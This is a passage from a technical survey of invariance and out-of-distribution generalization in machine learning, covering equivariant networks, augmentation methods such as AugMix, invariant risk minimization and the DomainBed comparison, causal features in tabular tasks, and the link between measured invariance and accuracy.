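| Training interactions | Equivariant model, any orientation | Ordinary network, familiar orientations | Ordinary network, random rotations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.939 | 0.900 | 2.03 |
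| 64 | 0.677 | 0.565 | 2.07 |
| 256 | 0.541 | 0.213 | 2.02 |
| 512 | 0.433 | 0.217 | 3.15 |

At familiar orientations, the ordinary network did better at every training set size, and with 512 interactions it had half the equivariant model's error. On randomly rotated examples, its error never fell below 1.6. Longer training reduced the equivariant model's advantage on rotated examples but didn't reverse it. When Wang trained the ordinary network for a fixed number of passes over the data, its error on these examples fell to about 0.6 with 2,048 interactions, still more than twice the equivariant model's. It then rose to 0.96 with 8,192 interactions, as the network fitted the familiar orientations more closely.

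The equivariant model's error of 0.43 is uniform but only moderate, a little more than halfway from predicting no change to predicting perfectly. Wang points out that uniform error means the model's accuracy carries over to transformed data, not that the accuracy is high. The setting also favours the method, because the simulated three-dimensional world follows rules that the equivariant network can represent easily, and real physics may not follow such rules. All the experiments ran on a laptop, so they provide no evidence about large models.

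Augmentation over the whole group closes most of the gap. On simpler tasks where the ordinary network's ratio was 67 in two dimensions and 951 in three, training on examples rotated to every orientation reduced it to 1.06 and 1.46. With enough data, the augmented network's average error over all orientations fell below the equivariant model's. Covering only part of the group did not work, and neither a larger network nor more data from the covered orientations made up for the missing ones. When Wang augmented over half the circle, using 16 times as many scenes and a much larger network raised the ratio from 29.8 to 48.9, because the error fell faster on the orientations in the training data than on the rest.

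Small departures from exact equivariance can matter when a model's predictions guide actions. Wang had a planner use the three-dimensional models to turn objects to a target orientation. The planner's final error was 40% larger at unfamiliar orientations with the ordinary network, 7% larger with the augmented one and no larger with the equivariant one. The equivariant network achieved this only when the planner was equivariant too. With a planner that treated some directions differently, the network's results on individual tasks varied with orientation, although the average difference was close to zero.

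The guarantee also no longer holds when the system being modeled lacks the symmetry. Wang added a force-like term along one fixed direction, which an equivariant model cannot represent. With the term at its strongest and 512 interactions, the equivariant model's error on new orientations was 0.84 and the other model's was 0.94, a difference within the variation between runs.

*EquiVLA* (2026) tests the idea in robot models that take camera images and written instructions and output movements. Its equivariance covers eight rotations, 45 degrees apart. When the scene was rotated by up to 25 degrees in either direction, the equivariant models succeeded more often than a non-equivariant baseline. The constant-error result does not cover angles between these rotations, so this is evidence that approximate equivariance also helps, at least for moderate rotations.

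### Can a network learn the transformation from examples?

Building in a symmetry requires knowing it, and augmentation requires being able to produce the full range of transformations. It would be easier if a network could learn from some objects that rotation doesn't matter and apply this to others. *On the Ability of Deep Networks to Learn Symmetries from Data* (Perin and Deny, 2024) tested this on handwritten digits. Perin and Deny trained networks on nine of the ten digits at eight angles and the remaining digit at every angle except upright, then tested them on upright images of that digit.

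A plain network, a convolutional network and a vision transformer all did considerably worse on the missing pose than on ordinary test images. Training for more than 1,000 passes over the data didn't help, but using more closely spaced angles did. Perin and Deny explain this with the theory of very wide networks. Like kernel regression, these networks predict from similarity to the training images. An upright 5 gets the right label if the most similar training images are slightly tilted 5s. When the angles are farther apart, images of other digits may be more similar. Either way, the network does not apply what it learned about rotating a 3 to rotating a 5.

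Larger models trained on photographs had the same weakness in 2024. *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* (Ollikka, Abbas and Perin, 2024) found that people recognized these objects very well, while image networks and most vision-language models, including Claude 3.5 and GPT-4, were brittle. Very broad training data may have given Gemini 1.5, the exception, the coverage that the others lacked, but the comparison can't establish that. When people saw the images only briefly, their performance dropped to the networks' level, which suggests that recognizing an odd pose takes extra processing.

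*Latent Equivariant Operators for Robust Object Recognition* describes a network that adds such a processing step. Dinh and Deny placed blue handwritten digits on random checkerboards and rotated them in steps of 36 degrees. They left out the digit 9 and trained the network only on angles up to 72 degrees in either direction. An encoder turns the image into 70 numbers, and a learned 70-by-70 matrix φ represents one rotation step. For an image rotated by k steps, the network applies the inverse of φ k times, which should return the 70 numbers to their values for the upright digit. A classifier then predicts the digit.

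Training uses two copies of each digit, rotated by k₁ and k₂ steps, and adds a penalty when their corrected encodings differ:

‖φ^(−k₁)E(x₁) − φ^(−k₂)E(x₂)‖²

The network can extrapolate because a large rotation is a small one repeated. If φ correctly represents 36 degrees, then φ³ represents 108 degrees, which never occurred in training. Training also penalizes φ if applying it 70 times doesn't lead back to the starting point. The designer doesn't have to specify that the transformation is a rotation or that ten steps complete the circle.

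The angle is unknown at test time, so the network tries every possible correction and keeps the one whose result lies closest to a set of 2,000 reference examples. Without the matrix, a network of the same design classified 74% to 79% of digits correctly within the training range and 25% to 32% outside it. With the learned matrix, accuracy was between 85% and 89% at every angle. It rose above 95% when Dinh and Deny supplied the true angle, so most of the remaining errors came from choosing the wrong correction.

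The extrapolation was weaker for horizontal shifts. Accuracy fell from 94% for a shift of two pixels to 72% for 14 pixels, the largest shift, where the network without the matrix reached 28%. A matrix fixed in advance to match the transformation kept accuracy at about 90% for that shift, about 18 percentage points higher than the learned matrix.

The network also learns from more than examples, because training uses the number of steps by which each image has moved, which ordinary photograph collections don't include. Dinh and Deny note that nobody has shown such methods extrapolating on large, complex datasets, and that theory doesn't yet explain how far beyond the training range a learned matrix stays accurate. Their experiment does show that a network can generalize to new angles without training data that cover the full range, if it can learn one step and repeat it.

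### Blur, noise and weather

Many common shifts don't move an image along an orbit that anyone can write down in advance. Fog, camera noise and motion blur vary in countless ways, and they destroy information. Two photographs of different animals can become identical after enough blurring, and any model must then be wrong about at least one of them. Rotations can't cause this problem, because one can undo them. For corruptions, the realistic aim is to limit the increase in error. (Changes of background or style that no known transformation describes call for other methods.)

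The usual test sets are CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C, which contain standard test images altered by 15 kinds of noise, blur, weather effects and digital distortion, each at five strengths. ImageNet is a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. *AugMix* (Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues, 2019) cites an earlier finding that error rose from 22% on the ordinary ImageNet test set to 64% on ImageNet-C.

AugMix combines varied augmentation with consistency regularization. It makes three altered copies of an image, each with one to three random operations such as rotating, shifting or reducing the number of colour levels. It then blends the copies with random weights, and blends the result with the original to keep the image from changing too much. Hendrycks and colleagues left out operations that overlap with the test corruptions, such as noise, blur and contrast changes.

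The network receives the original and two such blends, and outputs three lists of class probabilities, p₀, p₁ and p₂. If M is their average, the training loss is

L(p₀, y) + λ · ⅓ [ KL(p₀, M) + KL(p₁, M) + KL(p₂, M) ]

The part after λ, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is zero only when all three predictions agree.

AugMix reduced one convolutional network's error on CIFAR-10-C from 26.9% to 11.2%, a 58% reduction, and its error on clean images from 5.2% to 4.9%, a 6% reduction. Unlike in the comparison of large and small training sets, the benefit is greater in the shifted setting in both absolute and relative terms. The standard network was already trained with flips and crops, so these figures measure the benefit of adding more invariance to a network that already had some.

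Most of the improvement came from the variety of training images. Random operations alone lowered the error to 17.0%. Adding the consistency loss lowered it to 14.7%, adding blending instead lowered it to 13.1%, and adding both lowered it to 11.2%. The consistency loss therefore reduced the error by about two points, with or without blending. AugMix also made predictions more stable. In short videos where a distortion gradually changes, the prediction differed between neighbouring frames 4.2% of the time with standard training and 1.6% with AugMix.

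Hendrycks and colleagues included an adversarially trained network in the same comparison, which gives an early indication of whether one invariance carries over to another. Its error on CIFAR-10-C was 26.2%, almost the same as the standard network's. But its clean error was 17.1%, so corruption added only 9 points, compared with 22 for the standard network. Some of the stability against small perturbations carried over to corruptions, but the lower clean accuracy cancelled nearly all of the benefit.

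### Does invariance to one change carry over to others?

A test may be unfair even when its corruptions are left out of training. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, found that training on blended copies of shifted images improved accuracy under motion blur, while training on colour changes did not. Slightly shifted copies of an image, when overlaid, look very much like motion blur, so the network had in effect trained on the test corruption.

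To measure such resemblance, Mintun and colleagues ran images through a trained network and recorded how much each change moved the values in its last hidden layer, averaged over images. Call this average movement v(g) for a change g. The distance from a set of augmentations A to a corruption c is then the distance to the closest augmentation in the set:

minimum over a in A of ‖v(a) − v(c)‖

where v(c) is averaged over many random versions of the corruption. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 with all 512 combinations of nine basic augmentations. For 12 of the 15 corruptions, the rank correlation between this distance and the error was above 0.6.

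They then built ten new corruptions that were unlike those in ImageNet-C but about equally hard for a network trained with default augmentation. Its error was 58.1% on the old set and 57.7% on the new one. The table shows how many percentage points several augmentation methods took off these errors.

| Augmentation method | Reduction on ImageNet-C | Reduction on dissimilar corruptions |
|---|---|---|
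| AutoAugment | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| Patch Gaussian | 8.8 | 1.1 |
| AugMix | 8.9 | 5.3 |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 17.1 | 9.4 |

Patch Gaussian, which adds noise to square patches, did as well as AugMix on the standard benchmark, but it lost nearly all its advantage on the new corruptions, while AugMix kept more than half. These results are averages, and the gains vary widely between corruptions. DeepAugment with AugMix lowered the error by 31 points for one kind of noise but by only 2.3 points for a pattern of dark sparkles.

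Mintun and colleagues also found that only a small share of the training images needs to resemble a corruption for a model to handle it well. In a test that mixed impulse noise with motion blur, error on noisy images stayed low unless almost none of the training images were noisy. Adding unrelated augmentations did little harm. A broad set of augmentations is therefore a sensible defence against unknown corruptions, because it is more likely to include one that resembles them.

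Benchmark scores have since risen much higher. Siedel, Regmi and colleagues (2025), in *Stylized synthetic augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness*, reached 93.54% accuracy on CIFAR-10-C by combining standard augmentation with synthetic images, some rendered in other styles. The remaining error of 6.5% is close to the clean error of older networks. But accuracy on the same 15 corruptions doesn't measure how well the network would handle a different one.

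*A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness* (2025) compares augmentation methods on common corruptions, dissimilar corruptions, adversarial attacks and changes of domain, and links robustness gains to whether a method produces images close to the originals. In its analysis, style changes produced no such images and gave no gain. Siedel and colleagues succeeded with restyled images, but they combined them with synthetic data and other augmentations, so the two results don't necessarily conflict. Their success suggests that the value of an augmentation depends on what it is combined with.

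A robot experiment shows the limits of transfer especially clearly. *REDACT* (Kirdwichai, Driskell-Poole and colleagues, September 2026) trained simulated four-legged robots to cross gaps, steps and hurdles using a depth camera, which records the distance to each point in view. It trained a standard convolutional network separately on each of four camera faults. Flying pixels are random wrong distances at scattered points, Gaussian noise slightly changes every distance, dropout removes irregular patches, and a simulated vine sometimes hangs across the view. The table gives the percentage of runs in which the robot reached every checkpoint at the most severe setting of each fault.

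| Fault in training | No fault | Flying pixels | Gaussian noise | Dropout | Vine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.9 | 9.3 | 37.3 | 4.4 | 38.1 |
| Flying pixels | 91.1 | 87.0 | 84.0 | 13.4 | 46.9 |
| Gaussian noise | 88.0 | 66.3 | 86.3 | 17.3 | 41.4 |
| Dropout | 77.9 | 35.6 | 72.1 | 69.2 | 41.3 |
| Vine | 88.3 | 1.9 | 25.3 | 3.5 | 83.0 |

Training with dropout nearly doubled success under Gaussian noise, from 37.3% to 72.1%, as expected from the work on image corruptions, but training with Gaussian noise did little for dropout. Training with the vine made the robot perform worse under both kinds of noise, so invariance to one disturbance can leave a model more sensitive to another.

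Kirdwichai and colleagues achieved broader robustness with a different design. Their network divides the view into 24 regions, makes a separate prediction from each, and excludes regions whose predictions are unusually far from the rest. It also has a deeper image encoder and is trained with parts of its internal features missing. Without any camera faults in its training, it succeeded in an average of 74% of runs across the four faults, while the standard networks averaged 37% on faults absent from their training.

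Switching off the rejection of odd regions cut the success rate with the vine from 65.7% to 39.0%, but made no difference under Gaussian noise, which affects all regions alike. The design still had a trade-off between faults, since adding dropout to its training raised the success rate under dropout from 47.6% to 95.0% but lowered it under flying pixels from 91.2% to 75.3%.

*VLM-RobustBench* (2026) tested recent vision-language models on corrupted images and found that larger models are not necessarily more robust and that weaknesses differ between model families.

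## Does learning what stays stable across environments help in new ones?

A model trained on pictures of cows in green pastures may fail on a cow standing on a beach. No rotation, crop or blur turns one picture into the other, so a designer can't define the change as a transformation and train against it. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) uses this example to explain how pictures from several environments, such as different countries, could help. If 80% of the cows in one country stand in green pastures and 90% in another, the link between cows and green backgrounds varies, while the link between cows and their shape does not. A model restricted to features whose relation to the label is the same in every training environment therefore has to ignore the green background.

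Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all the examples pooled together. Pooling discards which country each example came from, so nothing in the training objective discourages the model from relying on the grass.

### From causes to invariant risk minimization

The idea comes from research on cause and effect. *Causal inference using invariant prediction* (Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2015) starts from the fact that the distribution of a quantity Y given all its direct causes stays the same when something disturbs variables other than Y, as long as nothing interferes with Y itself. This may not hold for other predictors.

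A small example from Arjovsky and colleagues has a cause X₁, a target Y and an effect X₂:

Y = X₁ + noise with variance σ²

X₂ = Y + noise with variance 1

X₁ also has variance σ². If we predict Y from X₁ alone, the best coefficient is 1 in every environment. If we use both variables, the best weight on X₂ is σ²/(σ² + 1), which is 0.91 when σ² is 10 and 0.95 when it is 20. With σ² = 10, adding X₂ cuts the average squared error from 10 to 0.91. But if a new environment fixes X₂ at a million, the prediction from both variables is wrong by about 900,000, while the prediction from X₁ alone is as good as before.

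Invariant causal prediction, developed by Peters and colleagues, looks for the causes of a variable Y by testing every subset of the other variables. For each subset, it fits a linear model of Y and checks whether the errors have the same distribution in every environment. It then returns the variables that all the passing subsets share. The set of true causes passes with high probability, so any variable the method returns is very likely to be a real cause. In data from yeast with and without deleted genes, one gene's activity varied much more after the deletions. The difference was no longer significant once Peters and colleagues accounted for a second gene's activity, which makes the second gene a plausible cause. If the environments don't differ at all, even the empty subset passes, so the method returns no variables.

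The number of subsets doubles with every added variable, so 30 variables already give more than a billion. The method also needs variables that could be causes, and a single pixel doesn't cause anything to be a cow. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore proposed invariant risk minimization (IRM), which learns the features instead of selecting them. A representation Φ turns the input into features, and a classifier w turns the features into a prediction. If Rᵉ is the average loss in environment e, the aim is to

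minimise Σₑ Rᵉ(w∘Φ) over Φ and w,

subject to: w is the best possible classifier on top of Φ in every training environment e.

The sum favors accurate classifiers. The condition excludes features like grass because the best classifier would give grass more weight in the country with 90% green backgrounds than in the country with 80%, so no single w could be best in both.

Checking the condition exactly would require a separate optimization in each environment for every candidate Φ. The practical version replaces it with a penalty:

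Σₑ [ Rᵉ(Φ) + λ · ‖∇w Rᵉ(w · Φ)‖² ], with the gradient taken at w = 1

Here Φ is the whole model and w is a number that multiplies its output. If the gradient is not zero, making all the predictions a little more or less confident would lower the loss in that environment, so the model is not optimal there. The constant λ sets the weight of the penalty.

### Coloured MNIST

Arjovsky and colleagues tested IRM on a dataset they built from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They labelled the digits 0 to 4 as 0 and the digits 5 to 9 as 1, and flipped the label for a random 25% of images, so the shape of a digit gives the right label only 75% of the time. They then coloured every digit red or green. The colour agreed with the label for 80% of images in one training environment and 90% in the other, but for only 10% in the test environment. The first two rows of the table follow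 from these numbers, and the others are measured.

| Rule or method | Accuracy in training environments | Accuracy in reversed test environment |
|---|---|---|
| Best rule based on colour | 85% | 10% |
| Best rule based on shape | 75% | 75% |
| Ordinary training | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Ordinary training on greyscale images | 73.5% | 73.0% |

Ordinary training learned the colour rule and probably also memorised some individual images, since no rule based on colour and shape can exceed 85% accuracy in the training environments. IRM mostly learned the shape rule. Its accuracy was 16.6 points lower than ordinary training's on familiar data and 49.8 points higher on reversed data.

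The penalty works here because no single level of confidence in colour is right for both training environments. Suppose a model predicts the label from colour with a score of h or −h, which corresponds to a confidence c. The gradient in the penalty is then h · (c − p), where p is the share of images whose colour agrees with the label. A confidence of 85% is too high where p is 80% and too low where p is 90%, so neither gradient is zero. Shape agrees with the label in 75% of images in both environments, so a model that predicts from shape with 75% confidence makes both gradients zero.

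The penalty is tiny, however. With the usual logistic loss, the colour rule at 85% confidence has an average loss of 0.42 and a penalty (the squared gradient) of about 0.0075, while the shape rule has a loss of 0.56 and no penalty. The shape rule therefore can't have the lower total unless λ is at least about 19, and someone has to choose λ.

The example also shows that this kind of invariance helps only when the shift is large enough. The colour rule is right as often as colour agrees with the label, so the shape rule, which is right 75% of the time, does better only when colour agrees less often than that. In a new environment with 78% agreement, which is already outside the training range, the shape rule would still be less accurate. By the measured accuracies, IRM does better on a mixture of familiar and reversed data only if more than a quarter of the inputs are reversed.

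Removing the colour from the images worked better than IRM, with 73.0% accuracy on the reversed data. When someone knows which change to ignore, as with exact transformations of the input, it is better to build in that knowledge and keep IRM for cases in which nobody knows.

### How many environments are enough?

Coloured MNIST has two training environments and only one misleading feature. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, studied what happens when there are more such features. In their data model, some features have the same relation to the label in every environment, while dₑ environmental features have a relation that varies between environments. They assumed unlimited data, so sampling error cannot explain any failure.

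If the inputs are a linear mixture of these features and the model is also linear, IRM finds the right predictor only when the number of training environments is greater than dₑ. Otherwise, some combination of environmental features can look stable by coincidence. Suppose the scanners at two hospitals each leave two marks, A and B, on their images, with equal amounts of noise. At the first hospital, disease raises A by 2 units and B by 1. At the second, it raises A by 1 and B by 2. The sum of the marks rises by 3 at both hospitals, so a model that uses the sum satisfies IRM's condition. But the sum doesn't help predict disease at a third hospital where neither mark is related to it.

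With E environments, a combination of marks has to satisfy E equations and has dₑ adjustable weights, so a solution generally exists when dₑ ≥ E. Adding this combination to the stable features lowers the training loss, so IRM selects the wrong model. Arjovsky and colleagues had proved that IRM succeeds with enough environments, but their condition was even stricter. They called it pessimistic because two environments were often enough in their experiments.

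For nonlinear models, Rosenfeld and colleagues constructed a predictor that uses only the stable features for inputs close to the training environments and all features for other inputs. Its invariance penalty is almost zero because hardly any training inputs fall outside the region where it uses only the stable features. In a sufficiently different environment, it makes the same predictions as an ordinary model on nearly all inputs. If the environmental correlations reverse strongly enough, it is wrong on almost all inputs. The proof does not show that training would find this predictor, but it does mean that a small penalty on the training data is no evidence that a model will stay invariant far from that data.

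The practical version of IRM has a further problem because it checks only whether the output needs rescaling, not whether any better classifier exists. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) proves that this weaker check can make the method miss natural invariances even in very simple problems and generalize worse than ordinary training.

### Ordinary training as a competitor

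Two of the four people who proposed IRM later ran the comparison that most damaged its reputation. In *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) built DomainBed, a collection of seven image datasets, each with several environments. One dataset, for example, has photographs, cartoons, sketches and paintings of the same kinds of object. They hid one environment at a time, trained on the rest and tested on the hidden one. They compared ordinary training with eight specialised methods, gave each the same number of attempts to find good settings, and trained 45,900 networks in all.

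No specialised method beat ordinary training by more than one percentage point on average. The table shows IRM's results, which depended heavily on how its settings, including λ, were chosen. The figures for Coloured MNIST are averages over the three possible choices of hidden environment.

| Data used to choose the settings | Coloured MNIST, ordinary | Coloured MNIST, IRM | All datasets, ordinary | All datasets, IRM |
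|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar environments | 52.0% | 51.8% | 67.0% | 66.0% |
| Each training environment held out in turn | 34.2% | 36.3% | 63.8% | 62.9% |
| The test environment itself | 58.5% | 70.2% | 68.9% | 69.2% |

On Coloured MNIST, IRM had a large advantage only when Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz chose the settings with data from the test environment. Ignoring colour lowers accuracy on familiar data by about ten points, so the λ with the best accuracy on that data is too small to make the model ignore colour. Real users don't have labelled data from the environment they are worried about, and if they did, they could train on it.

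The comparison is weaker evidence against invariance in general than it may seem, because the winning baseline, ordinary training, already had a good deal of invariance to transformations. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz gave it a large network and, on all but the two MNIST datasets, strong data augmentation with crops, flips and colour changes. They describe augmentation as a way of removing features, which helps if those features are the ones that vary between environments. They claimed only that well-tuned ordinary training was hard to beat on these datasets, not that other methods could never do better.

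### Matching the features themselves

Unlike IRM, several methods in DomainBed try to give the features the same distribution in every environment, so that nobody could tell from the features which environment an image came from. Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, showed that this can make errors unavoidable. They studied two environments, with labelled data from one and unlabelled data from the other.

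Suppose 10% of patients at one hospital have a disease and 40% at another. If the features have exactly the same distribution at both, any classifier that uses them will diagnose the disease in the same share of patients, r, at both. Its error at each hospital is at least the difference between r and the true share, so the two errors add up to at least |r − 0.10| + |r − 0.40|, which is never less than 30 percentage points. Zhao and colleagues proved a general lower bound of this kind that also covers imperfect matching. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) states that when label proportions differ, better alignment of the features means worse joint error. It proposes matching the features separately within each class.

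Equal label proportions don't guarantee success either. In another example from Zhao and colleagues, the inputs are numbers spread evenly from −1 to 0 in one environment and from 1 to 2 in the other. The label is 1 for every number between −½ and 1½, so one simple rule is correct in both environments. Adding 1 to the first group and subtracting 1 from the second matches their distributions perfectly. After the shift, however, the label is 1 above ½ in the first environment and below ½ in the second. Any classifier that labels a shifted number correctly in one environment therefore labels it incorrectly in the other, so the two error rates add to 100%.

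This argument does not apply to IRM, which lets the distribution of the features vary and requires only that the same features imply the same label probabilities in every environment. Arjovsky and colleagues, who proposed IRM, criticised feature matching for enforcing the wrong invariance. Different label proportions can still cause problems for IRM, because they can make even a good feature's relation to the label unstable. For example, the same symptom is stronger evidence of a disease in a hospital where the disease is more common.

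### Correlation shift and diversity shift

Defenders of invariant learning can reply that most of DomainBed tests a different kind of shift from the one invariant learning is meant to handle. *OoD-Bench* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two ways in which features that don't determine the label can change. In correlation shift, features seen in training relate differently to the label, as when the colours reverse in Coloured MNIST. In diversity shift, new features appear, as when a model trained on photographs has to classify sketches.

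They measure both on a scale from 0 to 1. Let p and q be the distributions in the training and test environments, and let z be a feature that doesn't determine the label. S contains the values of z that occur in only one of the environments, and T contains those that occur in both. Then

diversity shift = ½ ∫ |p(z) − q(z)| dz, over S

correlation shift = ½ ∫ √(p(z) · q(z)) · Σy |p(y|z) − q(y|z)| dz, over T

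In Coloured MNIST, each colour appears in about half of the images in both training and test, but the chance that an image's colour matches its label falls from 85% in training to 10% in test. The correlation shift is therefore about 0.75 and the diversity shift is zero. If the test digits were all blue, a colour absent from training, the diversity shift would be 1 and the correlation shift would be zero.

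IRM compares how the same features relate to the label in different environments, so it can detect a misleading colour but can't learn about a style that no training environment contains. On four datasets where diversity shift dominates, Ye and colleagues found that ordinary training averaged 70.5% accuracy, IRM 70.3% and the best method 71.1%. Most of the methods they tested beat ordinary training on at most one of the two types of shift. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz noted that Coloured MNIST is the only one of DomainBed's seven datasets in which the environment affects how images relate to labels. An average over DomainBed is therefore a poor measure of how well IRM handles the problem it was designed for.

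This reply defends the theory convincingly, but it doesn't help a user who can't tell which shift is coming. Ye and colleagues' method for estimating the two quantities needs labelled examples from the test environment. *Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026) still calls the distinction particularly useful, and traces correlation shift to a hidden variable that influences both the label and some of the features.

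Average accuracy may also be the wrong measure for methods meant to limit errors in the worst environment. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) proposes a method based on assumptions about cause and effect. On real datasets, the method's average accuracy was only competitive with that of the baselines, but its worst-environment accuracy was higher than all of theirs. In the same paper, choosing settings by a test of statistical independence worked better than choosing them by validation accuracy, which addresses the weakness that DomainBed exposed.

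### A link to adversarial training

Xin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Connection between Invariant Learning and Adversarial Training for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, looked for a method that handles both types of shift. They noticed that adversarial training with small perturbations is roughly ordinary training plus a penalty on gradients, which resembles IRM. But adversarial training perturbs each image separately, while IRM's penalty is based on the average loss of a whole environment.

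They therefore proposed domain-wise adversarial training, which uses one perturbation δₑ for all the images in an environment. To a first approximation, the penalties are

adversarial training: ε · average of ‖∇ₓ loss‖ over all images

domain-wise adversarial training: ε · ‖average of ∇ₓ loss over the images in environment e‖

In the domain-wise penalty, gradients that point in different directions for different images cancel out, leaving a direction that raises the loss for many images at once. If all the animals in one environment stand on grass, the shared perturbation will mostly affect the grass, because the animals differ in shape and position.

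Xin and colleagues showed that IRM's penalty is the square of a reweighted version of the domain-wise penalty, with extra terms from the network's biases. The match is closest when each environment contains only one image, but IRM isn't used that way in practice. The link is therefore a good source of ideas for new methods, but it doesn't imply that a network trained against small perturbations will ignore misleading backgrounds.

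In their first test of the idea, they trained on images whose backgrounds came from other pictures of the same class, then tested on images with backgrounds from random classes. Accuracy was slightly higher with domain-wise adversarial training (72.6%) than with ordinary training (71.9%). They also report that the method consistently beat ordinary training on standard benchmarks, under both correlation shift and diversity shift.

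### Causal features in real tables

It is hard to say which features of an image are causes, but experts can make a reasonable attempt for a table with columns such as age, education and smoking. Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, classified features this way for 16 prediction tasks in areas such as health, employment and education. For diabetes, they counted education and former smoking among the clear causes. They put obesity in a wider group of arguable causes, because diabetes treatment can also lead to weight gain, and they counted high blood pressure as an effect.

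In all 16 tasks, models that used every available feature had the best accuracy, within the error bars, in both familiar and new environments. Their accuracy also often fell less in the new environment than that of models that used only clear causes of the target. In the five tasks with known effects of the target, adding those effects to the causes improved accuracy in new environments, although the theory warns against using effects. IRM and related methods did no better than standard models trained on the arguable causes. Invariant causal prediction was run on six tasks and reported causes in only one.

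The restricted models had far fewer features. The tables for two of the hospital tasks have 7,491 features, of which Nastl and Hardt classed five as clear causes. In seven of the 16 tasks, models limited to clear causes often did little more than predict the most common label. Some true causes were surely missing from these lists, and the theory guarantees nothing without the full set. But models using the wider lists of arguable causes didn't beat those using the full tables either. With few exceptions, neither did models using any of 500 random selections of features per task. The exceptions came from a task about predicting whether a student will answer a question correctly, and they all left out the skill that the question tests, which is almost certainly a cause.

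Nastl and Hardt say that their findings don't contradict the theory, because its guarantee concerns the worst case under arbitrarily large changes. In their simulations, causal features did best only after a strong shift, just as the shape rule in Coloured MNIST does better only when colour predicts the label poorly enough. They also suggest why using all the features works better under milder shifts. If two populations differ only in how common each kind of person is, and not in how a person's features relate to the outcome, the same predictor is best for both. Dropping any informative feature then only reduces accuracy.

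*A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* (2025) re-examined these tasks in defence of the causal approach. It found that many non-causal features had a stable relation to the target, while several supposedly causal ones did not. On this view, the earlier study did not test whether causal predictors generalize better, because it never checked that the chosen features were stable. That is a fair criticism of the feature lists, but if experts can't tell from causal knowledge which features will be stable in ordinary tabular data, users have to measure stability directly, and they can do so only in environments they already have.

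The two sides therefore disagree less about the facts than about who has to prove what. Invariance across environments can help a great deal when a misleading correlation reverses, provided that the training environments show that the correlation varies and the penalty is set correctly. There is little sign that it helps under the milder shifts found in most benchmarks. *Out-of-distribution Generalization for Total Variation based Invariant Risk Minimization* (2025) extends IRM and builds on work that learns how to divide data into environments instead of requiring environment labels. *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (2026) still addresses the basic question of whether invariance helps when data are limited. Nastl and Hardt put the burden on proponents of causal methods to provide realistic datasets where these methods succeed. They suggest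 two candidates, predicting deaths from pneumonia outside hospitals and predicting deaths in a hospital that has changed its record-keeping system.

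## Do models that are more invariant also generalize better?

One way to study whether invariance helps generalization is to train networks with and without it. An easier way is to take many trained models and check whether the more invariant ones are also more accurate. Deng, Gould and Zheng (2022), in *On the Strong Correlation Between Model Invariance and Generalization*, compared 150 image classifiers this way and found that invariance and accuracy were strongly correlated on both familiar and shifted data. But this correlation doesn't show that invariance improves accuracy, and there are several reasons to suspect that neither causes the other.

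### Effective invariance in 150 models

Their measure, effective invariance, compares a model's predictions on an image and on a transformed copy. Let p be the probability that the model assigns to its top class for the original, and pₜ the probability of its top class for the copy. The score is

√(p · pₜ) if the two predicted classes agree, and 0 if they differ.

If a model outputs "cat" with 90% confidence for a photograph and "cat" with 40% confidence for an altered copy, it scores √(0.9 × 0.4) = 0.6. If it outputs "dog" for the copy, it scores 0, however confident it is. Deng and colleagues averaged this score over a test set. To make the copies, they either rotated the images by 90, 180 or 270 degrees or removed their colour.

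Of the 150 models, 100 were trained only on the ImageNet training set, and the other 50 were also trained on much larger collections. The eight test sets were the ordinary validation set, three newly collected versions of it called ImageNet-V2, and one set each of sketches, blurred images, artistic renditions (ImageNet-R) and photographs that an earlier network had misclassified (ImageNet-A).

For rotation, the correlation between effective invariance and accuracy was between 0.910 and 0.929 on the four test sets they tabulate. A correlation of 1 would mean that all the models lie on a rising straight line. They first rescaled accuracy to stretch differences near 0% and 100%. For colour removal, the correlation was 0.900 on the validation set, 0.868 on one version of ImageNet-V2 and 0.940 on ImageNet-R. They attribute the ImageNet-R figure to the dataset's unusual styles, which make it important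 not to depend on colour.

The result held for 90 CIFAR-10 models, with correlations above 0.90 for rotation and above 0.83 for colour on one familiar and two shifted test sets. The relationship was less consistent on ImageNet-A and the blurred images, where 83 of the 150 models had less than 20% accuracy. The correlation was still at least 0.88, but the rank correlation, which compares only the order of the models, fell as low as 0.70. Most models trained only on ImageNet had similarly low accuracy, while those trained with extra data formed a separate group, so the high correlation partly reflects the difference between the two groups.

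Extra training data also seemed to raise invariance and accuracy more than augmentation did. Deng and colleagues compared three ResNet-50 networks trained with extra data to 14 trained with special augmentation, and they call the finding an initial observation. Five of the 14 are adversarially trained, so the group does not represent ordinary augmentation well. The difference was also clearest on ImageNet-A, which consists of images that a ResNet-50 got wrong, so other ResNet-50 networks with the same training data are probably at a disadvantage on it.

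### Confidence is part of the score

A model's effective invariance can rise with its confidence even if its invariance stays the same. Suppose three models give exactly the same output for every image and its rotated copy, and their average confidence is 60%, 75% and 90%. Their effective invariance is then 0.60, 0.75 and 0.90. If each model is right as often as its confidence implies, their accuracies are also 60%, 75% and 90%, so effective invariance correlates perfectly with accuracy even though all three models are perfectly invariant.

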